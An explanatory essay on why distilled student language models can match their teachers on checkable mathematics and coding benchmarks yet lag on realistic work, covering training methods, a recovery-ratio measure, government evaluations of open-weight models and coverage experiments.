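# Why a Student Model Can Match Its Teacher on Verifiable Benchmarks Yet Fall Behind on Broader Realistic Tasks

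## Students, teachers and checkable tasks

Distillation means training one language model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of a stronger model, the teacher. The student is often smaller and cheaper to run. Developers usually test the student on mathematics and programming benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that a program can grade. The student often scores within a few points of its teacher or outscores it. But it can do much worse than those scores suggest on long, varied or loosely specified tasks.

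In a hypothetical example, a company trains a small student on several hundred thousand worked solutions from a large teacher. Both models correctly answer 27 of 30 competition mathematics problems, each with a whole-number answer. The company then gives each model a week of office work. Each must reconcile the quarter's supplier invoices, follow up on those that do not match, work out from a shared drive which discount policy applied in March, and write the finance director a page on what went wrong. The teacher finds that the policy document is out of date and asks for the current one. Despite its equal mathematics score, the student applies the old policy to all 140 invoices and writes a tidy, confident page about the result.

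At least one released model partly fits this pattern. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Sina Weibo with 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It scores 94.3 on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, about level with DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions that lean on knowledge, it scores 70.2, while several larger models exceed 80, as Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*. The developers also note that they did not train it to call tools or to program as an agent. This evidence is only suggestive, because Xu and colleagues do not name the teachers they used, and DeepSeek V3.2 is just a rival with a similar score. The rivals' scores also come from various reports and leaderboards instead of one shared test. Finally, a program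 can mark GPQA-Diamond too, so the lower score there reflects a gap in knowledge and is not a direct measure of realistic tasks such as office work.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model reads a stretch of text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A 5,000-token solution takes 5,000 draws, each depending on all the text before it. All the training methods below change the model's parameters to make some tokens more probable in some contexts. They differ in where the training text comes from and how they determine which tokens to make more probable.

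The most common method starts from the teacher's traces, the written reasoning or sequence of actions it produces on the way to an answer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student learns to predict those traces token by token. At each position, training reduces a loss of −log π(y | c), where c is the question plus the text so far, y is the token the teacher wrote, and π is the probability the student gave it. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 and the student barely changes, whereas at 0.01 the loss is 4.6 and it changes a lot. SFT needs only the teacher's text, so it works even with a commercial model whose owner hides the probabilities. Developers also filter the text. Xu and colleagues kept several different solutions to each problem and threw out traces whose final answer was wrong or whose code failed to run. Checking answers this way is easy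 for a competition problem but much harder for a memo.

A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student on them directly. Suppose the teacher, partway through a sentence, gives "March" a probability of 0.6, "April" 0.3 and everything else a combined 0.1. An SFT example contains only the word the teacher happened to draw, while probability matching uses the whole distribution. Its loss is −Σ q(a | c) log π(a | c), summed over every token a in the vocabulary, where q is the teacher's probability and π is the student's. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that minimising this loss is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. SFT has essentially the same aim, since sampled text estimates the same distribution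 (Thinking Machines, *On-Policy Distillation*), but it gets less information from each position.

With fixed teacher text, both methods train the student in contexts the teacher created. In use, the student has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the attempt and the teacher scores each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's in the contexts the student reached. Thinking Machines compares SFT to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a strong player grade your own moves. The difference between teacher and student contexts matters most in long tasks, where an early mistake affects later steps.

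### Learning from a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not require a teacher. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under that name. In its version, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, and a program checks each answer against a known answer or a stated constraint, giving a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the rewarded answers.

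This feedback gives the student little information. In Thinking Machines' example, a student that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it mistook the order of operations or made a calculation error. A model that never succeeds also earns no reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. For each round of RLVR, Xu and colleagues removed the problems that their model solved every time or not at all.

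This is much of the reason students so often get both kinds of training. Training on teacher traces gets the student to succeed sometimes, and RLVR then reinforces those successes. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes a long process that begins with the traces. SFT on roughly a million prompts gives the model its initial reasoning behaviour, and further rounds of data generation, filtering and extensive reinforcement learning follow. Lambert thinks distillation now accounts for a smaller part of final performance than it did before developers scaled up reinforcement learning.

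Developers can also use distillation again at the end of training. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune one model on a broad mixture of data, then use reinforcement learning to turn copies of it into separate specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. These specialists then teach another copy of the fine-tuned model through on-policy distillation, so the teachers and student are the same size. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models whose developers have adopted this kind of step.

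When a released model matches its teacher on mathematics but lags elsewhere, imitation, reward or both could be responsible, and public information is rarely enough to tell which. Raschka notes that the VibeThinker-3B report does not include a controlled comparison for every training stage, so outsiders can't determine how much each stage contributed to the result. Most of the causal evidence therefore has to come from controlled experiments, in which researchers hold the starting model fixed and vary one thing.

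### What a program can mark

A task is verifiable, roughly, when it has a short answer that can be checked quickly and easily against one agreed standard of correctness. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives a longer list: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree. Most benchmarks lack the last property because each answer is either right or wrong, but averaging over many questions makes up for this. Wei also observes that preparation can make a task checkable. Answers to a competition problem are trivial to mark once someone has written an answer key, and solutions to a programming problem are easy to check once someone has written good tests.

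The properties that make a task easy to grade also make it easy to train a model on. According to a passage quoted in Willison (2025), a model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Mathematics benchmarks meet all these conditions. So the most popular tests draw heavily on the kind of work where training is easiest, and we should expect higher scores on them than on other tasks, even if no test questions leak into the training data. Wei goes further and proposes as a law that ease of training is proportional to verifiability. This is more a slogan than a measurement, but more verifiable tasks do seem easier to train on.

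Realistic tasks resemble actual use, and assessing the results takes judgement. They add several difficulties, most of which appear in the invoice week. It is long, so hundreds of small decisions build on one another. Its goal is unclear, because "what went wrong" could mean the sums or the supplier. Information is missing, and the model has to notice the gaps. The page for the director must be accurate, brief and tactful, and these standards can conflict. The shared drive and the accounting software may be unlike any tools the student met in training. The scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, formats its actions and feeds back the results, may also be unfamiliar. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that workplace tasks are usually tied to other tasks and other people. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has acknowledged that its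 own test suite differs from real work in similar ways. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the differences METR lists include automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with, and few tasks where resources are tight or mistakes have serious consequences.

The two kinds of task overlap. Repairing a bug in a large code repository is a long task that requires tools, but a program can check the repair by running tests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) turns office work into a benchmark, with tasks from 44 occupations based on the work of professionals who average 14 years' experience. OpenAI presents it as a step beyond exam questions and bug fixes. It is much closer to the invoice week than AIME is, but a fixed set of written tasks still leaves out some of what makes a week at work difficult.

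### The recovery ratio

Saying that a student "matches" its teacher needs a number that takes account of where the student started. The recovery ratio is

R = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before),

with all three scores from the same tasks under the same conditions. R is 0 if training achieved nothing and 1 if the student now equals the teacher. It goes above 1 if the student overtakes the teacher and below 0 if training made the student worse. The formula descends from a measure called "performance gap recovered", which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits to Burns and colleagues (2023). They used it in the reverse situation, with a strong model learning from a weak one's labels, and the top of their scale was the strong model's own score after training on correct answers.

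Ma and colleagues report this ratio. When they fine-tuned their student on the specialists' traces, its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 35.8 to 45.8. The teacher scored 51.2, so R = 10 / 15.4, or 0.65. On instruction following, the same student's R was 1.01. The same training run therefore closed about two thirds of the gap on one program-graded task and all of it on another.

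This is why R should be computed separately for each set of tasks. *Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method recovers 90% of the teacher's lead averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. From its individual scores, R comes to 1.72 on one of these, AMC23, and 0.71 on another, AIME 2025. An average that mixed mathematics with office work could be far more misleading. R is also not meaningful when the teacher has little or no lead. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the ratio as invalid when the starting model scores above the ceiling. Even when the teacher is ahead, a lead of three percentage points on a thirty-problem test is less than one problem.

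A student matches its teacher on benchmarks but falls behind elsewhere when R is near 1 on a verifiable set of tasks and well below 1 on a realistic set.

### Three explanations for the same gap

Suppose a student has R near 1 on competition mathematics and 0.4 on office work. We cannot tell why from these numbers alone, and the possible causes need different remedies.

A student may fall behind on broader tasks because it never learned the abilities they require. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers to a broad mix of user requests. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the models did not become more accurate on factual questions about Wikipedia subjects. Training on ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 questions of this kind raised their accuracy sharply.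 The models are now very old, but the comparison is still useful because the teacher stayed the same while the coverage changed, meaning how well the training examples represented the kinds of task on the test. If the student lacks the ability, hints and extra attempts should help little, but training on examples of the missing kind should help a lot.

The student may instead have the ability but not use it in the new setting. If asked directly whether the March policy was current, the student in the invoice case might well have checked the date and said no. Something similar may have happened when Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant on company documents mixed with ordinary chat. Its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%, and a short round of on-policy distillation, with the assistant's earlier version as teacher, brought it back to 83% without any loss of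 the new knowledge. The quick recovery suggests that the skill was still mostly there, but does not prove it, because the recovery itself involved training. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), distillation raised every student's average single-try score under lenient marking, but on every benchmark that score stayed at or below what the same student had reached before distillation when allowed 32 or 48 tries. Some of what looks like new ability after distillation may therefore be more consistent use of an existing one. A gap caused by unused ability should shrink with a reminder, a familiar format or a little practice in the new setting.

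The remaining possibility is that the benchmark never measured the ability. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 submissions that METR reviewed by hand was fit to merge as submitted. Even the four that had passed the maintainers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and METR estimated that passing work would take 26 minutes to fix on average. The sample is very small, the model dates from early 2025, and the study did not compare a student with a teacher. Still, a student and a teacher could plausibly pass the same tests with code of very different quality. The student would then already be behind on the benchmark tasks, and a person reading both sets of answers should find the difference on problems where the scores tie.

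## How large the gap is in released models

Most public evidence about this gap comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, has accused three of those companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of training on Claude's outputs, as the research group Epoch AI recounts in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). To the extent that this happened, the open models are students and the closed US models are their teachers. But outsiders don't know how much of the training came from Claude, or how the open models would have scored without it, so they can't calculate a recovery ratio. They can measure how far the open models trail the closed ones, and on which tests.

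### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five areas. It committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick out tests on which V4 happened to do badly. CAISI ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score to check its setup. It gave every model the same scaffold and token budget.

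CAISI counts two of the nine as held-out tests, whose tasks the developer could not have trained on or tuned against. In PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, an agent must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check the result. The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 contains abstract reasoning puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. The table gives percentage scores for V4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model.

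| Benchmark | Area | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 92 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 87 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 79 | 73 |
| PortBench | Software | 44 | 60 | 41 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32 | 46 | 32 |
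| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | not run |

V4 beats Opus 4.6 on four of the five mathematics and science tests and is a point behind on GPQA-Diamond. It trails by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 14 to 17 on PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI estimated V4's CTF-Archive-Diamond score from a subset of the tasks. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's suite, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

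V4 also does badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hard hacking challenges, so the gap can't be due only to secret tasks that DeepSeek could not prepare for. DeepSeek did not report a score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, so perhaps the company never tuned V4 towards it. CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench also involve a different kind of work from mathematics problems, because the model has to act, read the result and act again. We can't tell from the suite whether unfamiliar questions or unfamiliar work lowered V4's scores more.

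### Turning scores into a lag in months

To combine the tests into one figure, CAISI borrowed a method from human exams called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), come to e^(θ−δ), so a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and put ability on a scale where 200 points triple the odds.

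V4 comes out at 800 and Opus 4.6 at 999. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so Opus's are about 3 to 1 and Opus solves it about 75% of the time. If V4 solves a task 97% of the time, its odds are already 32 to 1, and tripling them only takes Opus to 99%. The same difference in ability is worth 25 points on the harder task and 2 on the easier one. (Benchmark averages mix tasks of all difficulties, which is why the PortBench gap is 16 points and not 25.)

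We should therefore expect a near-tie on an easy test even if nobody prepared a model for that test. GPT-5.4 mini, at 749, scores between 90 and 93 on the three mathematics benchmarks, and GPT-5.5, at 1260, scores between 96 and 100. On PortBench they score 41 and 78. Mathematics tests of this kind barely separate models that are 500 points apart. Most of V4's uneven-looking profile could belong to any model of its general ability, and GPT-5.4 mini's profile is very similar.

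The formula does not predict V4's lead over Opus 4.6 in mathematics. If each model had a single ability figure, the stronger model should be ahead on every benchmark, apart from noise. V4's largest lead, 5 points on OTIS-AIME-2025, is only one and a half problems out of 30, so it could be noise. A much clearer reversal appeared in late 2025, when CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It beat Claude Opus 4 on OTIS-AIME-2025, 84.3 to 66.7, but scored 56.2 to Opus 4's 66.7 on SWE-Bench Verified and 50.5 to its 66.7 on CVE-Bench, a hacking test. A single ability figure for each model cannot explain those results. The reversal may partly reflect an unusual mix of strengths in Opus 4, though, because OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss also beat it on OTIS-AIME-2025 and lost to it on SWE-Bench Verified. Against GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking led only on SMT 2025, by about a point.

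The estimated lag in months also depends on how the five areas are weighted. CAISI weights them equally, but if it had counted only mathematics and science, V4 would have been about level with Opus 4.6. The pace of progress matters too, since the same difference in ability takes less time to develop when the leading models are improving faster. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi says a later Moonshot model is fewer months behind than its predecessors were, but that each month now represents more progress.

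### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 41.7 on PortBench, compared with 60.7 for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker on that benchmark than even Opus 4.6. It also scored lower than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, with 75.3 compared with 87.1. In mathematics, it was slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on two benchmarks and slightly behind on one.

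Those mathematics scores depended on a prompt from Z.ai that specified how to format the explanation, answer and confidence level. Without it, CAISI got scores 5–10% lower. If Opus 4.8's scores had stayed the same, a drop of that size would have turned GLM-5.2's two narrow leads into deficits. Formatting instructions can therefore cause a difference of a few points between two models.

Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That gap is shorter than V4's eight months, but it may not reflect an improvement, because the results CAISI lists for GLM-5.2 no longer include ARC-AGI-2, the test on which V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by the most points.

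For Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, government testers have published only hacking results. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI could run only some tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best US models got to step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting a flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the best US models did so on 20 tasks on average.

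Kimi K3 looked far stronger in other comparisons. Of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published scores, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, by scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). It also finished ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of outputs, not by a program's marking. Open models are evidently not always weaker on tasks that a program can't mark.

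### Public tests against private ones

A broader 2026 analysis compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks are public and eight are private, meaning their questions are unpublished. The analysis divides each benchmark into thresholds, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the time from when the first closed model crosses a threshold to when the first open model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed some of the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

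Across about 110 such measurements, open models were 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4–6 months behind on public ones. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has grown since. The analysts suspect that open developers leave some benchmark questions in their training data or tune their models towards the public tests. They also speculate that the lag on real work is larger still, but they have no data that tests this.

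Several features of the data could exaggerate the gap on private tests. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty installation can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Some of the tests are also only partly private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and companies with closed models have seen ARC-AGI tasks through their own interfaces. This exposure would help closed models cross thresholds early. Luck may also favor closed models, because the first model to cross a threshold tends to be one that had a lucky run, and benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones.

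CAISI ran V4 itself and still found a long lag, so faulty hosting is less likely to explain the whole difference. A harder problem is that private tests differ from public ones in content. For instance, all three benchmarks that the analysts class as reasoning are private, and that category has the largest gap. Neither the analysts nor CAISI can separate the effect of hidden questions from the effect of a different kind of question.

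### Why other estimates are shorter

Epoch AI estimates that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This rule is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in only 5% of the resampled versions of the data. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag would be six months. Epoch also warns that its index may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies do not always release their best models.

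The choice of index can matter more than the rule. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, and puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind the frontier and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. CAISI puts the same models about eight and six months behind, so the two measures give different answers about which model was closer to the frontier when it came out.

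*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, using a related Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in early December 2026, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days before Kimi's weights were released. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since Kimi's release. Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A lag measured on release day shows open models at their closest to closed ones, while Epoch's average also includes the time between releases.

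Researchers disagree about the trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models match the first closed model of each generation in half the time it took in the previous generation. Open models took 8.5 months to catch o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to catch Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the current generation of agents. These shorter catch-up times don't necessarily contradict the growing gap in the analysis of 17 benchmarks, because closed companies have usually released better models by the time an open model matches the first one of a generation. Cloutier and colleagues also chose their benchmarks partly for popularity, which makes them likely targets for tuning.

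They prefer Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, and largely to benchmarks being an imperfect measure of real work. This is one firm's preference, but it concerns realistic tasks, which most of the other evidence here does not. A longer task does not necessarily mean a longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's task-length data, close to Epoch's figure for benchmarks in general.

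### How much of the gap comes from distillation?

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's poor hacking results support the accusation. Closed models' safeguards block many requests for help with hacking, so a student trained on their outputs would see few examples of such help.

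If that were the general explanation, distilled models would lag more in hacking than elsewhere, but GLM-5.2 lags less. CAISI found it level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of about four months, compared with six months overall. UK AISI also found a four-month lag on 70 narrow hacking tasks. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, fits the explanation better, since Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag on Epoch's hacking index than Epoch's four-month general average. But a developer can also weaken a model's hacking ability on purpose. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

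The technology analyst Ben Thompson and Lambert disagree about how much distillation contributes to open models. Thompson has argued that it now takes place during reinforcement learning too and is becoming more important. Lambert thinks its main use is to seed reasoning behaviour before extensive reinforcement learning. He argues that using the strongest closed models as graders throughout reinforcement learning would be too expensive, and that their grades are too messy to help much. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek and others used Claude in something like a reinforcement-learning pipeline, but Lambert considers the number of samples too small to have had a substantial effect. Fable 5 came out too late to have been used as a teacher for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. The strongest model is also not always the best teacher, and open projects have often had better results with a smaller one.

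Kimi K3.1 Pro offers some support for Lambert's view. Maier reports that, according to Moonshot, the model differs from Kimi K3 mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. On Raschka's measure, the lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But outsiders can't check Moonshot's account, and the lag also depends on when companies with closed models released theirs.

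Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives distillation a larger role, estimating with low confidence that it could let a company match broad capabilities with several times less computing power. It notes that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil its R1 model into smaller ones, whereas MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch cites Lambert as saying that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, and it agrees with him that companies still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. The two positions differ mainly over quantities that only the companies know.

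Distillation may not cause the lag, even if it matters a great deal. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that alone could leave MiniMax's and Z.ai's models behind. Closed companies also have more users to learn from. Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) lists reinforcement learning on live user feedback as a possible advantage for them. Distillation could even be narrowing the gap, especially in new areas. Lambert thinks it is most useful when a developer moves into a field where US companies are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

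Comparing V4 with GPT-5.4 mini doesn't separate these explanations. GPT-5.4 mini comes from a US company with plenty of computing power and has almost the same profile as V4, but Epoch treats OpenAI's mini models as distilled from the larger ones. The similar profiles could therefore reflect distillation, or just that both models are weaker than Opus 4.6. CAISI's figures are good evidence that V4 and GLM-5.2 are further behind than their developers' chosen benchmarks suggest, but not evidence about what either model learned from a teacher.

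In early 2025 DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from R1, so we know these students' teacher, and Epoch compares the results. R1 scored 97.3 on MATH, a set of competition problems, 79.8 on the harder AIME, and 71.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where guessing scores about 25. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3, 72.6 and 62.1, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9, 28.9 and 33.8. The smallest student reached 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, although both are mathematics tests with answers that a program can check. Here the loss varies more with the test's difficulty than with its subject, as we would expect from the item-response model. But the comparison varies only the student's size, so it doesn't show how the same student would have done with different training examples.

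## What a student learns from the examples it is given

Training on a teacher's outputs corrects a student only on the prompts in the training set. With N training examples, training reduces

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is one example and ℓ(xᵢ) is the student's loss on it, such as the −log π loss of SFT. A prompt outside the set adds nothing to L, so two students could have the same training loss and handle a pile of supplier invoices very differently. Training on mathematics does change how a student handles invoices, because the same parameters produce all its answers. But whether the change brings the student closer to the teacher depends on how well it generalises. On-policy distillation has the same limit, because the developer still chooses the prompts.

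Here is a toy case with invented numbers. A student trails its teacher by 2 points on the kinds of task in its training data and by 30 points on every other kind. The benchmark contains only covered tasks, so it shows a gap of 2 points. If 70% of what users ask for is uncovered, the average gap in use is

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 30 = 21.6 points.

If only 10% of requests were uncovered, the gap in use would be 4.8 points, and the benchmark gap would still be 2 points. More training on covered tasks would barely reduce the 21.6-point gap in the original example, since even closing the gap on those tasks completely would only bring it down to 21 points. Halving the gap on uncovered tasks would bring it down to 11.1. In practice, coverage is a matter of degree, and nobody knows the share of uncovered requests for any released model.

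*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) measures the gap between trained and untrained questions in a skill that is fairly hard to check, judging which way to go at decision points in programming tasks. On the questions the student trained on, its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 92.9%, a gain of 44 points. On 390 questions from tasks it had never seen, its accuracy rose from 42.7% to 62.4%, a gain of about 20 points. Some of the 44 points must be memorised answers, which makes the gap look larger than it is. But the unseen tasks were still programming tasks, and a student might keep less of its gain in a different kind of work.

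### When training reaches tasks it did not cover

A student doesn't always get worse at tasks its training examples leave out. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters learned only mathematics from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. All four trained versions of the student improved their average score on four general tests of knowledge and common sense, and the versions that learned from their own attempts improved more. However, these tests are multiple-choice, and a student can improve on its old score while remaining far behind its teacher.

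In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait of its teacher, such as a preference, by training on outputs that have nothing to do with that trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces this mainly to a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. A system prompt that gives the teacher a trait acts much like adding such a vector, and training on the teacher's outputs installs a similar one in the student. The vector can then influence the student on prompts unlike any in the training data. Subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model, which a company distilling a rival's model usually can't arrange. The vector is also a constant bias, which is much simpler to pass on than the ability to notice that a discount policy is out of date.

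### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande and colleagues' comparison of broad and targeted training is still the clearest demonstration of how coverage affects what a student learns. They trained students with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. The broad training set contained conversations that users had shared online, answers from a public comparison of ChatGPT with human experts, and exchanges with chatbots on Discord. About 70 crowdworkers compared the students' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which, and found the students competitive. But the students' factual recall did not improve, and their scores on tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics stayed the same or fell, however much of this data they were trained on.

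Targeted training, which used ChatGPT outputs for one kind of task at a time, helped with summaries as well as facts. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, the test of Wikipedia facts, and on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which a program scores by word overlap with reference summaries.

| Model | ChatGPT data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student | none | 17 | 22.1 |
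| 7B student | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| 7B student | targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| 13B student | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| 13B student | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| 13B student | targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

For the 13B student, the recovery ratio on Natural Questions is −0.45 with broad data and 0.64 with targeted data. On summaries, it is 0.27 and 0.50, respectively. The broad set was very varied by the usual measures, since the typical prompt shared little wording with even its closest neighbour, but it contained little that resembled Natural Questions. A developer can therefore have varied data that still doesn't cover a particular task.

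However, targeted training may not have taught the student many new facts, because its roughly 6,000 examples for Natural Questions were too few to contain most of the facts on the test. The examples more likely taught the student to give short factual answers from knowledge it already had. Gudibande and colleagues similarly see fine-tuning in general as a light way to get a model to use what it learned in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. In their experiments, starting with a larger model helped far more than adding ChatGPT data.

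The raters missed all this because the students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained 13B model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the fully trained student and 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% before training to 98% after. In one example, the student's explanation of a reinforcement-learning method has the same opening, numbered points and summary as ChatGPT's, but the content is completely wrong. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the human raters'. A realistic test that relies on non-expert raters can therefore fail to show the gap too.

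### What reasoning traces changed

In 2023, developers mostly trained student models on ChatGPT's finished answers. Since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 with its reasoning visible, they have been able to train students on thousands of tokens of reasoning for each problem. The student can then imitate every step and does not have to work out for itself how to get from the question to the answer.

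Training on a teacher's traces can improve a student far more than training on questions and answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on traces from three commercial models. Its score on GSM8K, the set of school word problems on which the 2023 students made no progress, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and answers alone raised it only to 3.43%. The starting score below 1% suggests that the untrained model often failed to present its answer properly, so part of the gain may come from learning the format. On MATH, which is harder, the traces helped much less and the choice of teacher mattered more. The student scored 11.25% with answers alone, 12.09% with Gemini's traces and 16.33% with Claude's.

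Many closed models show at most a summary of their reasoning. Students in *The Distillation Game* learned something from summaries, though less than from full traces. Another approach is to train a separate model to generate plausible reasoning from a question and the teacher's visible answer. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) does this, but cautions that a student's higher accuracy doesn't prove that the reconstruction matches the teacher's real reasoning.

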